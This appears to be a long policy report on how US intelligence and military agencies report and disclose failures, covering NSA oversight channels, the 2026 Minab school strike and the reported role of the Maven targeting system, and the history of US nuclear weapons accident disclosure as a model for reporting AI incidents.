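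Walton, by then the surveillance court's presiding judge, told The Washington Post that his court lacked the capacity to investigate noncompliance itself. It had to trust the government's account, as it had before 2009.

The government has since published more about such errors, but often without the most important numbers, so outsiders can sometimes see that a problem is growing without knowing how big it is. According to POGO, a watchdog group, officials removed the number of searches that broke the rules from a later inspector general's report on improper NSA searches. Separate compliance data showed a 7.7% rise in improper searches between June and November 2022.

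### The standing reporting channels

The Intelligence Oversight Board is a small group that the president chooses from a larger panel of outside intelligence advisers. Agencies send it reports of activities that may be unlawful or contrary to a presidential order. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, calls these "questionable intelligence activities" and includes breaches of its own policies in the term. Its 2017 rules call for quarterly reports on most of these activities and immediate reports on the most serious. The rules also cover "significant or highly sensitive matters", which need not be illegal but could damage foreign relations or an agency's reputation.

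The Board does receive reports of software faults. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) listed "system errors resulting in improper storage or access" among the incidents in its quarterly report. This category would not cover a system that stored and accessed data properly but produced dangerously wrong intelligence.

Under the National Security Act, agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including any illegal activity and any "significant intelligence failure". The Act does not define such a failure or set a deadline in days. It also lets agencies protect especially sensitive sources and methods, which gives them some room to delay or narrow a notice.

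Employees can also lawfully take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the agency's head has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. An urgent concern can be a serious problem or deficiency in an intelligence activity, even if nobody broke the law. A disagreement over policy does not count.

| Channel | What triggers a report | Would a lawful but unsafe AI failure qualify? |
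|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court | A breach of its orders or a false statement to it | No |
| Intelligence Oversight Board | A possible breach of law, presidential orders or department policy, or a highly sensitive matter | Only if it broke a policy or was sensitive enough |
| Intelligence committees | Illegal activity or a significant intelligence failure | Yes, if the agency considers it significant |
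| Inspector general | A complaint, or the inspector general's own inquiry | Yes, if someone raises it |
| Employee's urgent concern | A serious problem, abuse, violation or deficiency | Yes, if an employee comes forward |

An urgent concern can take longer than 21 days if the process does not run smoothly. In May 2025 the inspector general for the whole intelligence community received a complaint that officials had restricted a highly classified report for political purposes. According to The Independent, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said in early 2026 that she had first seen the complaint two weeks earlier, when she had to advise on sharing it securely with Congress. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay came from doubts about the complaint and how much from the secrecy of its contents.

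#### Non-disclosure agreements at the NSA

An employee who fears that any disclosure is illegal may never use these routes. Congress therefore forbids agencies to spend money enforcing a non-disclosure agreement that lacks a standard passage about whistleblowers' rights. The passage preserves the right to tell an inspector general about lawbreaking, mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The last category could cover an AI failure in which nobody broke a rule.

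The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) found that the agency had not fully complied. Investigators identified five agreements that the NSA had written itself, of which one had outdated wording on whistleblowers and four did not mention them. The NSA had no list of all its agreements and nobody in charge of them, so there may be more. The inspector general's staff had warned the agency about possible problems before the formal evaluation, but it had not made the necessary changes.

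The passage was also missing from the template for an electronic form used in some of the agency's most restricted work. People usually sign this form, instead of a paper agreement, when they gain access to certain compartments, which hold information that even other cleared staff cannot see. An engineer on a secret AI program might therefore sign a secrecy agreement that doesn't mention the lawful exceptions.

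The gap may matter less in practice than it appears to, because new NSA staff also sign two forms from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that contain the passage, and every employee takes yearly training on whistleblowing. NSA managers accepted all three of the inspector general's recommendations. Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is considering a standard agreement for the whole government. With the right wording, that agreement could close the gap, but otherwise it could spread the gap to other agencies.

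#### The overseers in late 2026

Better forms will not help much if employees expect to lose their jobs for reporting problems. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that intelligence staff are learning from firings and withdrawn clearances that only silence protects their jobs. Losing a clearance is particularly serious in this field because it can end a career without a formal dismissal.

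The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, is also weaker. It published a long public study of the telephone-records program in 2014. President Trump has since fired members without cause, which left it without a quorum in 2025. James (2026) wrote in November, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, that a case over two of the firings could affect other agencies. Even at full strength, the Board would have no obvious reason to examine a model that mistranslated a foreign general, because its remit is privacy and civil liberties in counterterrorism.

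DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also took charge of AI policy at the White House in October 2026. Clayton now has a part in both setting national AI policy and hearing about AI failures in the intelligence agencies. He could use what he learns from failures to improve the policy, but the dual role also gives him a reason to want embarrassing failures kept quiet.

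The intelligence committees may become more demanding when the new Congress takes office in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Curlee's *After Good Faith* (2026) urges the new Congress to demand answers about the treatment of the intelligence agencies.

### A lawful but unsafe failure

Suppose an AI model summarises foreign telephone calls that the NSA has intercepted lawfully. For a month it attributes some speakers' words to the wrong people, and a dozen of its summaries reach other agencies before an analyst notices the errors. Nobody has searched an American's records or broken a court order.

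The surveillance court would have no reason to hear about it. The Intelligence Oversight Board probably would not hear about it either, unless the errors broke a department policy or caused trouble with another government. The agency would have to tell the intelligence committees only if it judged the failure significant, and a manager who had corrected the dozen summaries could reasonably decide it was not. The analyst could go to the inspector general, but most people would hesitate to file a whistleblower complaint about a software fault their colleagues were already fixing.

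If the same analyst had mistyped a digit and searched an American's number by accident, the NSA's compliance staff would have counted it as an incident. The difference arises because Congress and successive presidents built these channels mainly in response to spying on Americans, so they are much better at detecting illegal surveillance than bad intelligence. They would work reasonably well for an AI agent that searched a database without authority, because the alert list did something similar.

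The 2024 AI framework might have filled part of this gap before President Trump revoked it. A modest replacement would add material AI failures and near misses to the quarterly reports that the Oversight Board already receives. The agencies have staff with the necessary clearances who collect, classify and explain incidents every three months. These staff would need to work with engineers, since the NSA's lawyers and auditors spent more than two years overseeing an alert list they did not understand.

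## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Unnamed officials blamed out-of-date American intelligence, and people involved in the military's review told Bloomberg that Maven, the Palantir targeting system, recommended the site for attack. The Department of Defense has published no findings.

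The death toll varies by source. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 boys and girls (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). A separate UN communication in July gave a provisional figure of at least 168, based on information received. Stewart and Ali (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026) quote Iranian officials as saying that more than 175 children and teachers died. In March, Iran's ambassador gave a figure of 150 students (Reuters, 2026), which may leave out the adults. The Department appears to have published no count of its own.

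The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. It had once been inside the base's perimeter. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images in which a wall separating the two appears between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media, so anyone could have looked up what the building was.

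### Responsibility and cause

Reuters reported on 5 March that an internal US inquiry had found American forces probably responsible for the strike. Six days later, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported the same preliminary finding, citing two US officials familiar with the inquiry. The physical evidence is consistent with this finding. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base on the day of the strike, and Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. The UN mission also concluded that the United States hit the school with two cruise missiles.

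The government has said less in public. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg reporting. President Trump said on 24 June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American.

All public information about the cause comes from anonymous sources. Two of them told Reuters in March that the military may have used outdated targeting data. Just Security's summary of the preliminary inquiry attributes the error to old target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the armed forces with intelligence. The Washington Post (2026) reported that officials had mistaken the building for an arms depot. One of its sources recalled "some confusion" at first about why the site was on the target list.

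Later reports suggest that the military had several chances to catch the mistake. An analyst reportedly noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a tool not connected to the main targeting database. In July, three sources told CNN that the target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

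The two accounts imply different fixes. If nobody in the targeting process knew the record was out of date, the military needs to connect its databases and update them. If the software warned people and they went ahead, a better database would help less than a rule that requires someone to check a target before it advances.

The difference could also matter legally. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. The United States says it never intentionally targets civilians. A prosecutor would have to show more than an honest mistake, so a case would depend heavily on what the people who approved the target had been told about its age.

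### Whether AI contributed

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably a common human mistake in wartime and was unlikely to have come from new technology. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not create targets directly. Investigators were reportedly still examining an AI-assisted mapping system as a possible source of the error.

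Bloomberg's later investigation, as summarised by EconoTimes, attributed a larger role to Maven. People involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day of the war. The sources also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

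The March and October accounts can both be true. People failed to correct the record, and Maven may have passed their error along faster and with more apparent authority than a paper list would have. The October sources were better placed because they had taken part in the review, whereas the March officials spoke less than two weeks after the strike. But both groups were anonymous, and neither produced a document.

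As of early December 2026, the claim that Maven recommended the school comes from unnamed people with knowledge of the review. The Department has published no finding on whether it did. No public evidence shows whether staff would have chosen the site without Maven, though a person working from the same false record could easily have put it on the list too.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. His assessment matches the position of Pentagon officials, who say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes. These statements address who approved the attack, but not whether the recommendation influenced that person. The Patriot crews had the same problem in 2003, when they also gave the order themselves.

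By September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more open-source information, which might have included the school's website. The changes suggest that officials thought Maven could have caught the error, but not necessarily that Maven had caused it. The system still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so another outdated record could lead to the same recommendation.

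### The investigation

The ordinary accident rules are poorly suited to a deliberate strike like this one, and the military opened a command investigation instead. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in March that Central Command had appointed a general from outside the command to lead the investigation, WFMD reported. The Department has not named the general. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

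A command investigation is closer to the military's legal investigations than to its safety investigations, because commanders can use its results to discipline people. There is no public sign of a parallel safety investigation in which witnesses could speak in confidence. An analyst who clicked past a warning would therefore have had good reason to say as little as possible about it.

Reports conflict on when the general finished the inquiry. According to KEYT, legislators have said that he submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) says he probably finished in May. In June WMAL (2026) relayed an NBC News report that the inquiry was in its final stages, and on 13 July a Pentagon official told Reuters that it was "ongoing". These accounts could all be accurate if the April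 version was a draft that senior officers were still reviewing. Cooper told Congress in May that the case was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base.

#### What Congress asked for

On 11 March, within two weeks of the strike, 46 Democratic senators called for a swift investigation. The next day, according to The National, about 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth to make the findings public and to explain whether AI had helped to select targets, assess intelligence or make legal determinations. They also asked which Palantir tools the military had used in planning the attacks, and whether it had used Maven to identify the school as a target. No answer to the Maven question appears to be public.

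In June the Senate Armed Services Committee used its defence bill to press Hegseth for unredacted investigations of several strikes that harmed civilians, including the one in Minab. The bill would let his office spend no more than 25% of its travel money until he submitted them. Senators from both parties supported the provision, which also calls for "all relevant supporting documents". The committees could therefore receive Maven's records along with the general's conclusions. The provision will take effect only if the bill, which is still unfinished, becomes law.

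More than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote again on 13 July and gave the Department a week to respond. They requested the full investigation, an unclassified version for release, a briefing and a plan to prevent another such strike. They also asked about outdated intelligence, unconnected databases and technical safeguards, but did not repeat the House members' direct question about Maven. The Pentagon's public reply was the one-line statement to Reuters that the investigation was ongoing and it had no updates.

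Three months later, Representative Jason Crow was still asking Hegseth for the investigation's status. In a letter dated 13 October, he requested a release date by 26 October. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) quotes a policy analyst who thought the administration did not want to remind voters of the deaths. A month after the 3 November election, no version of the report appears to be public.

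A nine-month wait is not unusual, since Central Command took longer to explain both Patriot shootdowns of 2003. In those cases it said within weeks that a Patriot was probably responsible, but it has still not formally acknowledged that an American missile hit the school. The incoming Democratic majorities will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027, so the Department may soon have to give the committees the report even if it does not publish it.

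### The senators' letter of September 2026

On 21 September three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for a wider inquiry. They lead their party on the Senate's intelligence committee, armed services committee and defence spending subcommittee respectively. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to two reported failures.

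The senators pointed to two incidents. For Minab, they cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. In the other, the military called off a planned operation to intercept a target. Special Operations Command Pacific had reportedly distributed intelligence containing a possible AI hallucination (false information generated by a model). The senators warned of the danger of acting on such errors against "a nuclear-armed adversary", without naming one.

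If the report is right, the cancelled operation was the kind of near miss that outsiders almost never hear about. The senators seem to have suspected there were others, because they also asked investigators to determine whether the military had other significant failures in AI-assisted targeting that it had not disclosed.

The senators relied only on press reports for both cases, so their letter does not make Maven's role in Minab any more certain. The letter is valuable because it asks for an inspector general to investigate, and an inspector general can read classified logs and interview the people who used the software. It is unclear whether any inspector general has opened such an inquiry.

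### How the military assesses civilian harm

The Department's main rules on civilian harm have been in its Instruction 3000.17 since 2023. Broadly, when a command receives a report of civilian casualties, whether from its own troops, a journalist or a victim's family, it checks whether US forces were operating at that place and time. The command then assesses whether those forces more likely than not harmed civilians, and estimates how many. If so, the commander can acknowledge the harm, offer payments or order a fuller investigation.

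This kind of assessment mainly establishes whether harm occurred and how much. Staff could correctly conclude that an American missile had killed 157 people without asking what software had proposed the target. A fault in Maven would be more likely to emerge from an investigation of the cause, such as the one the general led into the Minab strike.

Specialists in civilian harm can also examine targets before a strike, which would have been far more useful here. Bloomberg reported that they did not assess the school, and it linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

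#### The inspector general's findings

The Department's inspector general reported on those cuts on 13 May 2026. The evaluation covered a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm and was not an inquiry into the strike. In a July letter to Hegseth, Crow and Warren (2026) quote many of its findings. The Department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four, but the inspector general later reclassified all 11 as "at risk" because work on them had stopped.

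Specialist staff had left across the Department, and the regional commands had reduced their staff and responsibilities because they expected senior leaders to abolish the program. The steering committee had not been active since December 2024. The Army had stopped paying for a platform for managing civilian-harm data, which could have made patterns across strikes easier to find. As of February 2025, Central Command had no civilian-harm regulation of its own. Crow and Warren asked whether it had adopted one before the war began a year later.

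Some of this may be unlawful. Congress requires the Department to have a civilian-harm policy and comply with it, and to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence that develops training and lessons. The inspector general found that the Department did not have "all of the personnel and capabilities" needed to comply fully with its own instruction. The Center also lacked some of the tools it needed.

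The Department answered that it was reviewing the policy to make sure it reflected the current leadership's priorities. The office of Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, declined to produce a plan for returning to compliance, citing a review of the Center. That review was six months late by July, according to Crow and Warren. Hegseth believes more broadly that restrictive rules get in the way of winning. He criticised "stupid rules of engagement" at a press conference early in the war, according to The Public's Radio's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*.

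Officials from the Joint Staff and the regional commands disagreed with him on military grounds. They told the inspector general that the cuts increased the risk to troops and missions, and that misidentified targets waste munitions.

The evaluation suggests that the inquiry the three senators want could have trouble getting records. Colby's office withheld documents from the inspector general, refused a request to observe a steering committee meeting and did not give access to the system that tracked progress. The inspector general struggled to get even a committee's working rules, and the logs of a classified targeting system could be harder to obtain.

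### The records investigators would need

To decide whether an AI recommendation mattered, investigators have to reconstruct what the software received, what it produced and what people did next. The reporting on Minab suggests that the records of these steps are in several places.

| Record | What it could show | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The site's database entry on 28 February and its earlier versions | Whether the record was already wrong when Maven used it, and who had reviewed it | Defense Intelligence Agency |
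| Maven's inputs, software version and list of recommendations | Whether Maven only repeated the old label or also gave the site a higher priority | The Pentagon's Maven office or the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, with Palantir's help |
| Warnings on the screen and users' responses | Whether anyone saw that the intelligence was old, and how long they spent on it | The Maven office or Central Command |
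| Legal reviews and approvals | What the people who authorised the strike knew | Central Command |

The general may already have all of this, but if he does not, the gaps would affect the conclusion. Without the earlier versions of the database entry, an analyst could blame Maven for a label that people had left in place for a decade. If the record of warnings were missing, a commander could truthfully say he had approved the target, and nobody could establish whether he had checked how old the target information was.

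No public rule appears to specifically require the military to keep a targeting model's inputs, its outputs and records of the human checks on them. The Federal Records Act requires the Department to preserve records of its decisions, and agencies set the retention periods in schedules that the National Archives approves. A signed strike order is clearly such a record, but a ranked list that Maven generated and staff replaced a few minutes later may not be. The Department's principles for AI call for auditable methods and data sources but set no retention period. Classified rules may be stricter.

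Investigators can order people to preserve evidence once an inquiry begins, and in this case the inquiry began within days. Such an order would come too late for an error that nobody noticed for months. It also depends on someone thinking of the software as evidence, and in March officials were saying that technology was probably not to blame.

Logs alone might not be enough. The best test would be to rerun Maven on the February data with the label corrected and see whether it still recommended the site, much as Anthropic reran its transcripts with altered evidence. The Department would need the version of Maven it used in February, and the software has since changed dozens of times. DoD OIG (2026) dates the inspectors general's classified evaluation of Maven to 10 February, too early to cover the strike.

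The logging requirement in Gillibrand's bill would close part of this gap. To be useful in a case like Minab, the logs would have to include the software version and the warnings users dismissed, and someone other than the command that ordered the strike would have to hold a copy.

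## What governments disclosed about nuclear weapons accidents

Nuclear weapons programs are at least as secret as any AI program, but they are much older, and the government has declassified enough of their early history for outsiders to compare what officials said after an accident with what they knew. The American public now knows in some detail how a US hydrogen bomb nearly exploded in North Carolina in 1961, though the best evidence took 52 years to come out. There is still no public answer on whether Maven put the Minab school on a target list. The armed forces also publish the terms they use for nuclear weapons accidents, many of their reporting deadlines, and their rule on what to tell the public.

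### From Nucflash to Dull Sword

In messages about nuclear events, US forces use code words called flagwords to indicate how serious the event is. The criteria below come from the Department of the Air Force's *Weapons Safety Investigations and Reports* (2024), a manual that the Air Force and the Space Force must follow.

| Flagword | What it means | Events that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Nucflash | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained event that could create a risk of war | A possible nuclear detonation; the launch of a nuclear-capable missile; an unauthorised flight that another country could take for an attack |
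| Broken Arrow | An accident that could not create a risk of war | A fire or conventional explosion in a weapon; plutonium or uranium contamination; a jettisoned weapon; a real or perceived public hazard |
| Empty Quiver | The loss, theft or seizure of a weapon | Any such case |
| Bent Spear | A serious incident short of an accident | Damage that needs major repair; a weapon armed without authority |
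| Dull Sword | A lesser safety deficiency | Minor damage during loading; a false signal that a weapon has armed; uncertified software on a weapon system |

A Nucflash differs from a Broken Arrow in how another country might react. A nuclear bomber that strays from its approved route could be a Nucflash even if nothing is damaged, while a bomb that burns on a runway at home is a Broken Arrow.

Air Force commanders must report the most serious incidents within minutes. The Department of the Air Force's *Operational Reporting* (2026) gives them five minutes from the incident to report a Nucflash to the national military command centre, by secure chat and then by phone. They have 15 minutes for Pinnacle reports, which cover other events of national interest. In both cases they must send a written report within an hour and may not delay it to gather more facts. The instruction does not list Broken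 Arrow, but *U.S. Definitions of Nuclear Incidents*, a copy of older reporting rules, classes it as a Pinnacle report, so the 15-minute limit probably applies.

These reports go to the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer. A separate Department of Defense instruction requires the chairman to notify the secretary and the White House immediately of any incident involving a US nuclear weapon, partly so that the United States can meet its treaty duty to warn Moscow.

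A safety report follows an accident. If the report is classified, it goes at least to the Air Force's heads of safety, operations, logistics and nuclear forces, the Air Force Safety Center, the command that had the accident and US Strategic Command. Investigators may change an event's flagword, the code word for its category, to a more serious one, but they need the Safety Center's agreement to change it to a less serious one.

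An AI reporting system could most usefully copy the Dull Sword category, because it covers harmless faults that the ordinary mishap system leaves out. A false signal that a nuclear weapon had armed would be a Dull Sword even if the weapon was untouched. The Safety Center looks for trends in these reports and posts a summary every quarter. The Air Force also forbids anyone to use them for statistical comparisons between units, which gives commanders one less reason to withhold reports.

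The Air Force has a procedure for reporting an incident in a special access program without revealing the program. In a "Crescent Edge" report, the caller gives names, an office and contact details, but not the program's name or what happened. Program managers decide whether an event warrants the call, so the procedure depends on their willingness to make it. It could be used to report an AI incident as easily as any other.

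### The public-information rule

None of these reports goes to the public. What the public hears depends on Department of Defense Instruction 5230.16, *Public Affairs Guidance for Nuclear Weapon and Radiological Material Incidents* (2023). The current version took effect on 24 October 2023 and replaced one from 2015.

By default, officials must answer any question about the location of nuclear weapons by saying that US policy is to "neither confirm nor deny the presence or absence of nuclear weapons", even when the location "is thought to be known or obvious."

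There are three exceptions:

- The officer in charge of the response "is required to confirm the presence of U.S. nuclear weapons or radiological material" if the public is, or may be, in danger from radiation or the weapon.
- The same officer "may confirm or deny" that weapons are present in order to "reduce or prevent widespread public alarm".
- Overseas, the Department's head of public affairs or the regional commander "may confirm" their presence for public safety, but only if the host government agrees. The public authorities must be notified if people are, or may be, in danger.

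The second exception used to be stronger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Exceptions to the “No Comment” Rule on Nuclear Weapons* quotes the 2015 version as requiring officials in the United States to comment both for public safety and to prevent alarm. An officer can now choose whether to comment when people are frightened but not in danger.

All three exceptions concern whether a weapon is present. An officer can comply with the rule by confirming that there is a bomb in a field, without saying how close it came to exploding. The equivalent for a military AI system would be admitting that commanders had used it in a strike without disclosing what it had recommended.

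### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Each could have exploded with the force of about four million tons of TNT. According to A&E Television Networks' *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*, the Air Force said at the time that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion.

*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) reconstructed what happened to one of the bombs from a 1987 government review and a film made by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the bombs' safety equipment. As the aircraft twisted apart, the strain pulled out an arming pin that the crew would normally have removed with a cord from the cockpit. The fall then disconnected a cable, which switched on the bomb's internal power. The pressure switches, parachute, timer and batteries all worked in their usual order.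 When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The bomb did not explode because one more switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

Sandia's engineers concluded almost at once that the safe setting had prevented the detonation. They said so in two early reports, one from February 1961, which were published by the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that collects declassified records. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told defence and diplomatic officials that crashes in North Carolina and Texas had come within "the slightest margin of chance" of a nuclear explosion. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". His memo became public in September 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser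 obtained it through a freedom of information request and gave it to The Guardian, according to Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light on the Time the U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013).

The near miss was partly public before then. Jones wrote his memo to correct a popular account of the accident, which had overstated the size of the bomb among other mistakes. But outsiders had no official evidence to tell which parts of the story were true. Some readers in 2013 still assumed the danger was exaggerated, and Wellerstein pointed out that they were contradicting the government's own specialists.

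Goldsboro provides the best argument in the nuclear record for collecting near misses. Sandia's film mentions some 30 other cases in which the type of switch that was the last safeguard in the crash had moved out of its safe position by accident. Someone who studied only the crash would have concluded that the safeguard worked, but the records of these smaller failures showed that it might easily have failed.

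### Palomares and Thule

The Air Force kept flying armed B-52s around the clock. On 17 January 1966, one collided with a tanker aircraft over the south-east coast of Spain. Three of its four hydrogen bombs landed around the village of Palomares, and the fourth fell into the sea. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs that hit land exploded and scattered plutonium over farmland.

Spain's dictatorship learned about the bombs quickly and helped limit what Spaniards heard. Reporters soon reached the village, where they could see troops with radiation detectors. Three days after the collision, the US Air Force acknowledged that the bomber had been carrying nuclear weapons, described them as unarmed, and said there was no danger to public health. It did not admit that a bomb was missing until early March, after ships and submarines had spent weeks looking for it. They recovered it on 7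 April. American troops shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants to the United States, but some plutonium remained, and the two governments were still discussing a further clean-up half a century later.

Two years later, on 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. The conventional explosives in all four of its bombs went off. According to a summary by the Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute, a US military laboratory, only the accidents at Palomares and Thule spread nuclear material widely. The US government acknowledged the bombs within about a day, because it would have been hard to decontaminate Danish territory without telling Denmark why.

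The crash was also a political problem for Denmark. Its government had told voters since 1957 that it would not accept nuclear weapons on Danish soil in peacetime, and the crash came two days before a general election. Ministers said the ban applied to Greenland and the airspace above it. That left Danes to conclude either that the Americans had broken the ban or that the bomber had crossed Greenland only because of an emergency.

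In 1995 the Danish government released a secret note from 1957 showing how Prime Minister H. C. Hansen had responded when the American ambassador raised the subject of nuclear weapons at Thule. Hansen avoided a formal request, which he would have had to refuse, but the Americans took his reply as permission. After the note's release, the United States told Denmark that it had kept nuclear weapons at the base for several years, until 1965. Danes learned that Hansen had helped undermine Denmark's policy against nuclear weapons on its territory 27 years after the 1968 bomber crash near Thule, which should have prompted the question.

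A policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons suited both the American and Danish governments. It kept information from the Soviet Union and let Danish leaders publicly support a popular ban on the weapons without having to enforce it. An ally that hosts a secret American AI system could have the same reason for not wanting to hear about the system's failures.

According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), the Pentagon ended the armed flights only after the Greenland crash, seven years after Goldsboro. McNamara knew how close Goldsboro had come to a nuclear explosion and remained defence secretary until early 1968, so secrecy does not fully explain the delay. But the public and most legislators had to weigh the value of the flights without knowing that one had nearly caused a nuclear explosion in North Carolina.

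### Damascus, Arkansas, 1980

On 18 September 1980, a maintenance worker in a missile silo near the small town of Damascus dropped a heavy socket, which punctured a fuel tank on a Titan II missile. Early the next morning the missile exploded, killing one airman and injuring 21 other people. The warhead landed in a ditch about 200 yards away, according to Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013).

Throughout the accident, the Air Force would not confirm to state and local officials that the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Titan II missiles had no purpose other than carrying one, so the refusal could have hidden very little from the Soviet Union. But the local sheriff and the state's emergency staff had to decide whom to move, and how far, without knowing whether to prepare for plutonium as well as toxic fuel. The warhead did not leak, so the refusal seems to have harmed nobody.

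The current rule should produce a better result. If fuel had been leaking into a silo beneath a warhead for hours, the officer in charge would find it hard to deny that the public was, or might be, in danger. But the same officer judges the danger and decides whether to disclose it, and nobody outside the chain of command can overrule that judgement in an emergency.

The Damascus explosion led to some disclosure. Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013) traces the Pentagon's official list of 32 accidents to it.

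### The Minot flight, 2007

In August 2007 a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, which flew them to Louisiana. In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), Schlosser notes that the missiles then sat unguarded for several hours because nobody realised they were there.

The Air Force classed the flight as a Bent Spear, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Of Bent Spears and Broken Arrows* (2008). Internal reporting worked reasonably well once someone noticed the warheads, and senior leaders in Washington heard soon afterwards. But no weapon was damaged and nobody was in danger, so the rule on public information did not require the military to disclose the flight. The public learned of it on 5 September, when Military Times published an account from anonymous officers. The Air Force confirmed the main facts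 and presented the results of its investigation in October, making an exception to its usual silence.

The National Security Archive says the incident eventually led to a major shake-up of the Air Force's leadership. Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the service's civilian and military heads in 2008. He might have done so without the leak, since he knew about the flight before the newspapers did and by then had also learned that the Air Force had mistakenly sent missile parts to Taiwan. Still, the leak let legislators ask about the flight and judge whether the response was adequate.

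An AI incident would probably look more like the Minot incident than the crashes. At Minot, crews moved nuclear warheads because they wrongly believed the missiles carried none, and no explosion revealed the mistake.

### Thirty-two accidents or a thousand

The official number of American nuclear weapons accidents rose from 17 in the first list, in 1968, to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980, according to Maggelet and Oskins (2014) in *How Many Broken Arrows?*. The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons* differs slightly, reporting that 26 summaries were released in 1977. It also states that there has never been even a partial accidental nuclear detonation, which Schlosser does not dispute.

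Schlosser used a freedom of information request to obtain a much longer document, the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967). The agency, which supported the military's nuclear forces, compiled the 225-page document for commanders and others responsible for the weapons. Schlosser puts the number of events at about 1,000 in less than ten years.

The two figures cover different kinds of events. The official list was generally limited to events involving an explosion, a fire, a release of radioactivity, a loss or theft, an accidental launch or a nuclear detonation. The 1967 document also includes cases in which a crane dropped a training bomb three feet, a lorry hit a parked trailer, or a forklift pushed boxes of explosive parts off a truck. Some of the accidents it lists involved no nuclear weapon, such as one in which a dummy bomb fell on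 a tennis court after its parachute failed.

| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 32 events | 1950–1980 | Accidents that the Department of Defense recognises under its own definition |
| About 1,000 events | July 1957–March 1967 | Accidents and lesser incidents, some with inert training weapons |
| At least 1,200 weapons | 1950–March 1968 | Weapons involved in "significant" accidents and incidents, according to a 1970 report for Sandia |

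The last row is a count of weapons, and a single crash could involve four of them. Truthdig's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone* reports at least 700 significant events involving 1,250 weapons over roughly the same period. The figure of 700 is probably the best public estimate of how many events specialists took seriously, and it is more than 20 times the official count.

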